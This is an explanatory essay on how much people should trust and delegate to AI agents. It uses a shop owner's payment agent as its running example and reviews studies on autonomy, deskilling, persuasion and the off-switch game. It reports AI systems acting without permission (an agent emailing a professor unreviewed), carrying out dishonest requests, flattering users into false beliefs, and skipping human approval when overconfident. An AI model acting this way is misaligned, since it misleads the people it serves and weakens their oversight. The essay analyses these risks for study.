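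It is less obvious that the owner should want an agent like this. People can't be careful about everything, so it helps when others' reliance on them directs their care to where it is most needed. A bookkeeper who worried as much about a £5 refund as about the wages would get little done. An agent that can check every payment with little effort needs this direction less, and the owner might prefer one that compares the bank details whether or not she says she is counting on it. But checking can't settle which bill to leave unpaid when there isn't enough money for all of them. To decide that, the agent has to consider who is depending on each payment, even if the owner only relies on the agent rather than trusts it.

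## What happens when people hand decisions to AI systems

Whether or not the shop owner can trust her AI agent, she has to decide how much to leave to it. Other people have already made decisions like hers, first with programs that give forecasts and more recently with agents that write software and send emails. Researchers can measure how much control these people give up, but it is harder to tell why they do it, because someone who stops checking a system may trust it or may just be busy.

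### A small say in the result

In the 2010s, some psychologists worried that people gave up too little control. Algorithms consistently forecast better than people, but many people refuse to use one once they learn that it makes mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for ways to reduce it in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). In three studies, participants who were rewarded for good forecasts chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they did better as a result. This was true even when the experimenters severely restricted the changes.

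It is a little puzzling that such small changes mattered. Suppose the shop owner's program sets Saturday's order at 100 loaves and she can change it by up to five. If she will sell only 60, five loaves hardly help. So people probably don't want the adjustment mainly as protection against bad forecasts. They may like having a say, like the quiz players who gave up money to bet on themselves. Letting people adjust a good algorithm may persuade them to use it, but it would presumably make a bad one more acceptable too.

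However, Logg, Minson and Moore later found in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. They noted that people already took advice from Google Search, Netflix and dating sites, but that some companies selling algorithmic advice tried hard to pass it off as human.

The two findings may be compatible, since algorithm aversion is a reaction to learning that an algorithm makes mistakes. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that trust in an AI system falls quickly when people see it make a mistake, especially on tasks they consider easy. The owner might order whatever the program suggests for months, then ignore it for good after it makes an obvious mistake, such as telling her to buy no milk.

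### From approving to watching

An AI agent acts by itself, whereas a forecast has no effect until someone acts on it. The agent's user can approve each action beforehand, or let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people choose between these two approaches when they use Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and changing software. By default, the tool asked permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval.

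People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the tool starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the tool, but have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening.

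This reading is plausible, but there are others. Some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which needs more correction. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked handing over control may have given up long before reaching 750 sessions.

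Interruptions also don't always show that a user was watching for mistakes. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% they stepped in because the tool was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic, which ran the study, sells the tool and used its own model, Claude, to sort these reasons.

The tool also returns control to people by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps only if the agent can tell when it is unsure, because an agent that is confident and wrong will not stop. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

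Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people seem to be less involved when the work is harder. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

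The shop owner should be careful about copying the programmers, because they can test a change before releasing it, while she may not be able to recall a payment. Anthropic similarly expects that people may be slower to move from approving an AI system's actions to watching them in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### The email nobody previewed

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech who were new to agents. Each student spent about 45 minutes giving five tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions. The table shows the average ratings for three of these questions.

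| Task | Success | Trust | Agent should ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students complained. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent did something its user would not have authorised, even if it did the job well. One student admitted having told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it.

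The complaint resembles the one against Baier's babysitter who paints the nursery purple, but it is weaker because the agent had followed an instruction. People seem to expect an agent to know which instructions should be checked before it follows them.

The study's claim that the students objected to the lack of permission rather than the quality of the work is only partly convincing. Most of them thought the email was adequate or good, but the email task had the lowest success score of the five. Some of their lack of trust may have come from doubts about the writing.

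Pochampally and colleagues also argue that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw trust. They considered the assignment check the most serious task, yet students trusted the agent with it about as much as with planning a schedule. They think students trusted it less with the email because the email couldn't be undone and another person would see it. But in the assignment check the agent only told students which file to submit, while in the email task it acted for them. They accept that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their design can't show which difference mattered.

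All the students did the tasks in the same order, with made-up documents and a test email account. Another agent might have shown them a draft, and then they might have had little to regret. The study is better evidence that people trust an agent more with some actions than with others. This fits the three-place form of trust, since a student could trust OpenClaw to write an email to a professor without trusting it to send the email.

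### Delegating dishonesty

Some people may give a machine discretion because they would rather not say what they want done. Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which participants reported a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

Others had a machine report for them. When they had to write explicit rules for its reports, about three-quarters remained honest. When they chose the data it learned from, about half did. When they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% chose full honesty. The effect appeared whether or not people had a choice about delegating.

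A vague goal seems to let people profit from a lie without having to tell or ask for one. They rely on the machine's discretion, but this has little to do with thinking well of it. The shop owner could do the same by telling her agent to "keep the tax bill as low as possible" and not asking how.

A human bookkeeper might ask what an instruction meant, or refuse to follow it. In further experiments, Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for large language models. People did not consistently ask the models for more cheating, but the models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest requests. Adding warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

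The stakes were small and the models are now old, so the rates may be quite different for today's agents. The finding about vague goals depends less on the model, because it concerns what people ask for. It also gives the owner a reason to distrust her own instructions when they omit something she would be embarrassed to write down.

### Using a system without trusting it

Trust is only one explanation of why people hand decisions to AI systems. Everett and colleagues distinguish judging a system trustworthy, having an attitude of trust towards it, and relying on it. Some people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because they are anxious about the risk. Conversely, in one cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either.

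People sometimes rely on an AI agent because it is convenient. An owner who would read every payment her agent makes if it took a second, but not if it took a minute, is skipping the check to save time. She could do the same with an agent she thought was rather poor.

Habit also explains some approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the tool's plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. Responding the same way to very different requests is better evidence of habit. If a business owner approves her AI agent's £4,000 payment to a firm she has never heard of as quickly as a £40 payment to the milkman, her speed reveals little about her opinion of the agent.

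People may also rely on an AI system because they have no real alternative. A later study by Anthropic found that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Some of them may trust it a great deal, while others may have deadlines they could not meet without it. Their hours of use do not show which is the case, just as the owner's dependence on a bookkeeper she inherited with the shop does not show what she thinks of him.

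Researchers could learn why people rely on a system by watching what they do after it makes a serious mistake. Someone who had trusted it for its reliability should become warier and start checking again. Someone acting from habit may carry on as before, and someone with no alternative may complain but keep using it. A person can reasonably forgive one mistake, but responses to several should begin to separate the groups. Researchers could also make checking effortless for some users and see whether they start to do it.

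People can approve an AI system's work carefully and still understand very little about it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that people who only have to accept or reject an agent's work can do so without knowing anything about it. He cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

Lumbroso proposes that for each important choice, an agent should record what would have made it choose differently. If the owner's agent reports that it held back a payment "for security reasons", she has nothing to check. If it says that it would have paid had the account number matched the one on the March invoice, she can check that reason against the invoice, though it could still be false. Lumbroso's examples of this working come mostly from his own projects, and he offers them as illustrations, not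 proof.

### Skills that people stop using

People who hand over a task for good reasons may lose the ability to do it well. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that points out suspected growths during the examination, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

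Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier patients and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The drop was six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it was probably not just chance.

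It is less clear that the AI caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience would lose their skills in three months. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate. If the only change had been that doctors did worse without the AI, one would expect the rate with it to be at least as high as before. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or perhaps the doctors had become worse at looking both with and without the AI.

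The study is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show how much skill, if any, the doctors lost. Doctors who are used to the AI pointing things out may instead be looking less carefully when it is off. They might recover from that within a few days of working alone, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild. A trial that kept some doctors from using the AI at all, and tested everyone without it at intervals, could help distinguish the two.

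Tomašev and colleagues give a more general argument for expecting people to lose skills, which goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation. Routine work keeps people familiar with a system. If AI agents do it and leave people the difficult cases, people will be answerable for the cases they are least prepared to handle. Junior staff may never acquire the skills, because they usually learn by doing the simple tasks that firms automate first.

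The shop owner's checks could get worse without her noticing. After two years of barely looking at an invoice, she might spend the same hour on the accounts each week and catch half as many mistakes. She chose the agent when she could still make the payments herself, but she might end up keeping it because she no longer knows how.

### How much discretion to give the agent

Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework for deciding how much to leave to an agent. They think this should depend on the task as well as the agent. Besides reversibility, the most useful questions for the shop are how much harm a failure would do, how easily someone can verify the result, how uncertain the situation is, and how much success depends on taste or judgement. The table applies these questions to the owner's accounts.

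| Task | Possible harm | Can she undo it? | Can she check it? | Suggested discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting invoices | Small | Yes | Easily | The agent does it alone |
| Paying a regular supplier the usual amount | Moderate | Sometimes | Easily, against past bills | It pays alone, up to a limit |
| Paying a new supplier or a changed account | Large | Rarely | With a phone call | It prepares the payment, and she rings and confirms |
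| Paying wages | Large | With difficulty | Easily, against the payroll | It prepares them early, and she confirms the total |
| Choosing which bill to leave unpaid | Varies | Partly | Hardly at all | It recommends, and she decides |

The framework has no formula for weighing the answers, so another owner might fill in the last column differently. The main benefit is that the owner no longer has to decide whether to trust the agent with "the payments" as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until someone can verify each part. The owner can check an amount against a delivery note and an account number against an old invoice. Separating these parts leaves mostly the choice between creditors, which she may want to make herself.

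Spending limits are useful because they work even if a user has misjudged her AI agent. Tomašev and colleagues describe digital mandates, signed permissions that let an agent spend only up to a set amount. If the limit is £500 a week and she checks the account every four weeks, the agent can lose up to £2,000 before she notices. If she checks every week, it can lose up to £500. She can therefore reduce her risk by checking more often or by lowering the limit, whichever is easier.

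They also suggest giving an agent more authority as its record improves, much as an owner might start a new bookkeeper on the £50 bills. They warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A record can also mislead when nobody is trying to game it. Suppose one invoice in 500 is forged. After 200 correct payments, there is still about a 67% chance (0.998^200) that the agent has never seen a forgery. In that case, the owner has learned only that it can pay genuine bills, which she may not have doubted. She could test it with a few fake invoices before raising the limit.

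Asking the owner to confirm everything would not be safer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without much thought, so an agent should let routine work through and demand more attention when something is uncertain or unexpected. Five requests a week, each with a reason she can check, would probably protect the owner better than 60 identical ones. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against adding a person merely to take the blame. If the owner told a shop assistant to approve payments he did not understand, she could blame him for a mistake, but his approval would not make one less likely.

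The agent may pass part of the work to other agents, for example to translate a foreign invoice. The owner can't be expected to inspect a chain of programs she has never heard of. Tomašev and colleagues propose points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask for new authority. In practice a company would have to accept the liability, and the owner should find out whether it does before she needs compensation.

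Some jobs are too simple to need an agent, with its limits and reports. If the rent is the same every month, a standing order will pay it. Other jobs may be worth doing by hand even though the agent could do them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that would otherwise go to AI, so that people keep their skills. The owner could do one batch of payments a month herself before looking at what the agent would have done. This would take her about an hour, and any difference between her payments and the agent's would show that one of them had made a mistake.

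## Keeping influence over systems more capable than their users

The shop owner can set spending limits and test her agent with fake invoices because she still understands the accounts. She would gain more from an agent that could also negotiate her lease, choose her stock and plan her taxes better than she or her accountant could, but she would find it harder to tell whether it was doing so well. The further a system's abilities exceed those of its users, the more they stand to gain by leaving decisions to it, and the less able they become to judge its competence, check its results or manage without it.

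Some tasks are easier to check than others. A poor chess player can see who won a game, and an owner who negotiates badly can still read the rent on a lease. But if the agent finds a way to save £3,000 in tax this year that will bring a large penalty in five years, the owner sees only the saving. She could ask another expert for a second opinion, as long as one as good as the agent is available. If none is, she could ask a different AI system, but it might make the same mistakes, particularly if it learned from similar data.

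Dependence can also make a mediocre agent seem more worth trusting, because Coleman's condition measures gains and losses against what would happen without trust. Suppose the owner has lost so much skill that doing the payments herself would now leave her £200 a month worse off than it used to. A good month of help is then worth £300 to her instead of £100, and a bad month costs her £700 instead of £900, so p need only exceed 0.7 instead of 0.9. She can now sensibly keep an agent she would once have turned down, even though the agent has not improved.

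### Influence that corrects nobody

An owner who can't check an agent's decisions could ask it to justify them and see whether its reasons convince her. This protects her only if bad reasons convince her less than good ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI systems persuade people, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

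The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people's views 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further still. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, but it still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

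The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05). So the owner should not trust a justification more because it is long. She might do better to ask for the two facts that matter most and look them up.

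In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave nearly 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers, whose firm had spent years collecting for the same charity.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. One persuasive conversation may therefore do little lasting harm. But the owner would deal with her agent every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

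People in the experiments were also paid to talk to strangers, and the AI had instructions to persuade the participants, which an agent that pays bills normally does not have. The experiments show that an AI can strongly influence people, but not whether people could have changed the AI's position, because its instructions fixed which side it took.

In ordinary use, people often invite the influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what a person went on to believe or do.

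Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe cases of some kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. People asked Claude whether a partner was manipulating them and what to write back, and some seem to have sent the messages it wrote word for word. A few later told Claude they regretted it.

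As Sharma and colleagues accept, asking for someone's verdict is not in itself a loss of autonomy, since patients sensibly defer to doctors. Flattery is more worrying, and it was the most common source of a risk of false beliefs. For example, a user says she suspects her colleagues are spying on her, Claude agrees emphatically, and she builds a larger theory on its agreement. The user and Claude influence each other, because her suspicion shapes its reply and the reply strengthens her suspicion, but neither corrects the other. A custodial trustee would have pointed out her reasons for doubt, including reasons to doubt the trustee himself.

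Users' approval is a poor guide to whether an AI system is disempowering them. People gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. Approval was below average when users showed signs of regretting an action or judgment, but above average when they showed signs of having come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. A developer that trained its systems only to please users in the moment might therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one model of the kind developers use to score answers during training, and found that its scores neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged replies with disempowerment potential.

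The problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. Claude classified the conversations, and two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its labels nearly always fell within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale, which is accurate enough to show a pattern but not a precise rate.

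### Institutions that stop needing people

People also depend on firms and governments, which are handing decisions to AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over these institutions without any AI system seizing power. In their view, institutions serve people as well as they do because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people. A firm needs workers, and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

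Hardin's account of trust describes a similar arrangement between two people, in which the trustee looks after the trustor's interests because he wants the relationship to continue. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove the reason to continue the relationship. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. A government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have less need of an educated or contented public.

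Competition could cause people to lose influence over AI systems even if few wanted that to happen. A firm that insists on human approval for every important decision may lose business to a faster rival. A shop owner has less freedom to read her invoices slowly if the shop across the road has cut its prices by letting an AI agent run everything. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but have less and less say, and a worse one, in which they struggle to afford land and energy that AI-run businesses can use more profitably.

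Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that institutions keep one another in check by arguing that influence between them can run in either direction. Governments can regulate firms that stop serving people, and the press and the public can object if governments stop listening, but firms can also influence governments and the public. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. A government that relied on AI companies for revenue would be in a weak position to regulate them.

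Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out too much of what people do. It includes feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People act on what they expect. Customers who think their bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail, and people who expect AI to take their jobs may strike or vote against it long before it could. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come from this anticipation as well as from the technology itself.

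This is a fair criticism of the story as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. Still, the two papers fit together better than Jedlička suggests. Strikes, tax revolts and soldiers' refusals work because somebody needs the people who take part, so they would work best early on, while people are still needed. The comparison with oil states also suggests that acting early matters. Norway stayed democratic after it grew rich on oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. People who want to keep their influence over institutions should probably write that influence into law while they still have the power to do so.

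### The off-switch game

Laws and votes will not help much if an AI system prevents people from stopping it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people stop, change or overrule it. They don't expect systems to be corrigible by default. A system can't finish its task if it is switched off, so almost any goal may give it a reason to keep itself running, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself.

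*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and wait for her to either let it act or switch it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for her, but it isn't certain what that is.

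Suppose the shop owner's agent is thinking of moving her coffee order to a cheaper supplier. It puts the chance that this would suit her at 0.9, in which case it is worth +10 to her. There is a 0.1 chance that it would be worth −20, perhaps because of an old quarrel that the agent knows nothing about. If the agent acts alone, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If it waits for an owner who never makes a mistake, she allows the change when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is

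0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is worth 2 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this goal never does worse by waiting for a human who always chooses what is best for her. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because her decision gives it information. She lets the robot act only if the action is good for her, and switches it off if that is the better outcome.

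Real owners make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the change is good or bad, then waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. An agent that thinks she errs more often than this would serve her better, by its own estimate, if it did not ask. The limit drops quickly as the agent becomes surer of itself:

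| Agent's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting for a faultless owner | Waiting stops paying if she errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A more capable system will presumably be confident more often, so it will have less reason to wait for people. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but the figures in the first column are the agent's own estimates and may be wrong. Suppose the owner errs 5% of the time. If the agent puts the chance at 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.9, it will not wait for the owner, although waiting would be worth 8.45 and acting alone only 7. The incentive to wait is therefore weakest when the agent is overconfident, which is when people most need to stop it.

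The kind of mistake the owner makes also matters. An owner who approves everything makes mistakes only about bad actions, but she gets all of those wrong. Waiting for her decision is worth exactly 7, the same as acting alone, so the agent loses nothing by asking, but she gains nothing either. An agent that could persuade her to approve whatever it proposed would leave her in the same position, with a working off switch that she never used.

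Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. The robot then has more reason to wait for her decision, since she will usually catch the disasters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Sometimes the robot clearly should not wait. In an example from the original paper, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to give him an off switch. The same reasoning could apply to adults if AI systems became that much more capable than they are.

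All this assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, an AI system has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. Neither knows what the other knows, and all four combinations are equally likely. If old code runs on the new version, it fails and the user loses 1. If new code runs on the old version, it crashes the computer and she loses 5. If the versions match, she gains 3 with the old version and 5 with the new.

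If the AI always asks first, the user does best to say yes only on the new version, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, with a value of 1.75, if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So an AI system can have a good reason not to ask even when it shares all its user's goals and the user always reasons well. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user more information can make the AI ask less often under the best joint plan.

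The problem disappears if the AI can tell the user everything it has observed, because she can then make the decision herself. In the example, the AI can do this in one sentence. But an agent that had compared 40,000 prices before choosing a coffee supplier could not give the owner all that information in a form she could use, and to rely on a summary, she would have to trust whatever wrote it.

### Why waiting is not a response to trust

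In the off-switch game, a robot waits for its user's approval because her decision is good evidence about what would benefit her. The robot may look trustworthy in McGeer and Pettit's sense, as if it were moved by her reliance on it, but her reliance plays no part. If two owners' decisions are equally good evidence, the robot has the same reason to wait for each of them, even if only one has gone on holiday counting on it to do nothing without her approval. Once it is sure enough of what would benefit her, it has no reason to wait, even though she is still counting on it to do so.

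A trust-responsive bookkeeper, by contrast, would ask the owner before changing suppliers because she was counting on him to, even if he was almost certain that she would agree.

An engineer could build something like this into the game by counting the lack of permission as a loss in itself. If that loss were 3, acting alone would be worth 4 to the owner instead of 7, and waiting would be better as long as she erred less than about 45% of the time. The agent would then weigh her wish to be asked against her other interests, and a large enough gain could outweigh it. The engineer could increase the loss until nothing outweighed it, but the agent would then also wait for the toddler. An agent that waits too often may still be the better choice for an owner who mainly wants to keep her say, even if its waiting is not a response to trust.

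### Control, mutual trust or mutual interest

An off switch is useful only while people can tell when to press it. There are at least three views about what people should do as that becomes harder.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, favours widening an AI system's discretion only as evidence accumulates that it can be trusted with more. A careful business owner treats a new bookkeeper the same way. This approach lets people stop at any point if the evidence turns bad, but the evidence depends on their ability to check the system's work. Suppose an agent makes 3,000 payments in conditions like those it will face later, and the owner, who would notice any mistake, finds none. She can then be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 payments. If she would notice only half of its mistakes, the same record would only let her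 be that confident of a failure rate below about one in 500, and if she would notice a tenth of them, one in 100. As the work gets harder to check, she needs a longer clean record to justify the same discretion. The company that sells the agent also has a financial reason to think that the record is already long enough.

Mazzu (2024) argues in *Supertrust* that permanent control is both impossible and dangerous. He thinks nobody can reliably control a system far more intelligent than people, and that AI systems learn from human writing full of plans to control them, so they absorb distrust of humanity before anyone tries to teach them values. He would instead model the relationship on the mutual trust of a family, building a disposition to trust and protect people into the earliest stage of training. People would keep controls for a while, as parents do with children, and make it clear that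 the controls were temporary.

As an illustration, Mazzu asked three AI models, 1,000 times each, for one-word answers to three questions: how humans intend to act towards a superintelligent AI, how it would instinctively respond, and what it would do as a result. The most common answer to the first was that humans intend to control it, and the answers that followed included reactions such as distrust and resistance. This is weak evidence, because asking about an instinctive response to being controlled strongly encourages a dramatic answer. Mazzu says his case does not depend on these results.

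Mazzu may be right that constant signs of distrust can do harm, as they did among people in some of the experiments on control. But children are born with tendencies that evolution has shaped over millions of years, and Mazzu agrees that engineers would have to build the corresponding tendencies into AI deliberately. They would then need a way to check whether they had succeeded. A system too clever for people to control is probably also clever enough to appear loyal when it is not. The parents in Mazzu's analogy lift their controls once the child has shown that it can be trusted, which brings back the problem of evidence that Anthropic's approach faces. The main difference is that he wants to promise in advance that the controls will end, and people might regret that promise if good evidence never came.

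The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose basing cooperation on mutual interest. If an AI system can achieve more of its goals by making deals with people than by fighting them, it has a reason to keep its agreements whether or not it cares about anyone. This requires much less of the system than family feeling does, and wary negotiators already cooperate on this basis. It can also work despite some difference in ability, because someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone slower. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from leaving him the typing and spending the time on surgery.

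The trade has to be worth more to the stronger side than what it could take by force, and something has to stop it from taking. The surgeon, for example, can't evict her secretary and use his flat as an operating theatre. Kulveit and colleagues' worry also applies here, because people may one day have little to offer that AI systems need. The proposal also assumes a system with aims of its own, which the owner's agent may not have. The owner wouldn't need to bargain if engineers could build useful systems without such aims.

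Anthropic's approach is the most sensible of the three for systems that people can still test, because its mistakes are the easiest to reverse. It offers the least guidance on what happens when testing no longer works. Mutual interest could then give some protection even if people can't tell what a system's motives are, provided they had arranged it while they still had something to bargain with. Mutual trust would be better than either if people could know they had it, but Mazzu gives them no way to find out.

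### Is less vigilance a sign of success?

Perhaps people could judge a system by whether they can relax around it. *On Human Defensive States, Black-Box Uncertainty, and Alignment as a Trust Exchange*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that an advanced AI system is not truly aligned with human interests if people must always stay on guard against it. The essay describes alignment as an exchange in which people stop watching the system once it becomes understandable and predictable enough. It compares AI with the science behind bridges and heating, which let people stop worrying about collapse and cold.

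This is partly right. Constant watching is tiring and expensive, and people can't keep it up, so a system that is safe only while they watch it is not very safe. But the comparison with bridges leaves out the inspectors. Drivers cross a bridge without thinking about it partly because engineers keep checking it for cracks, and it would be a mistake for the engineers to relax as well.

The larger difficulty is that persuasion can also make people less vigilant. The essay grants that a system might only appear understandable, so it treats reduced vigilance as necessary for alignment but not sufficient. A fall in vigilance is evidence of safety only if safe systems produce it more often than unsafe ones do. Suppose the owner thinks there is an 80% chance that her agent is safe, and then stops worrying about it. If safe agents put nine owners in ten at ease and unsafe ones only four or five in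 ten, her estimate should rise to about 89%. If persuasive but unsafe agents would put just as many owners at ease as safe ones, it should stay at 80%. The second case seems a real possibility, given the participants who could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

Reduced vigilance may not be necessary either. Some passengers are terrified on every flight, but their fear isn't evidence that the aeroplane is unsafe. The essay also says that a few years are too short to judge by and that the relevant period may be thousands of years, so nobody could use the requirement to decide whether to switch on a particular system.

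It would be more useful to ask whether people check an agent more when it performs worse. Researchers could give two groups of owners the same agent and secretly make it worse for one group, within limits that protected their money. If the owners with the worse agent soon began to check more, the other group's calm would be some evidence that their agent was working well. If both groups relaxed equally, their calm would show only that the agent was good at putting people at ease.
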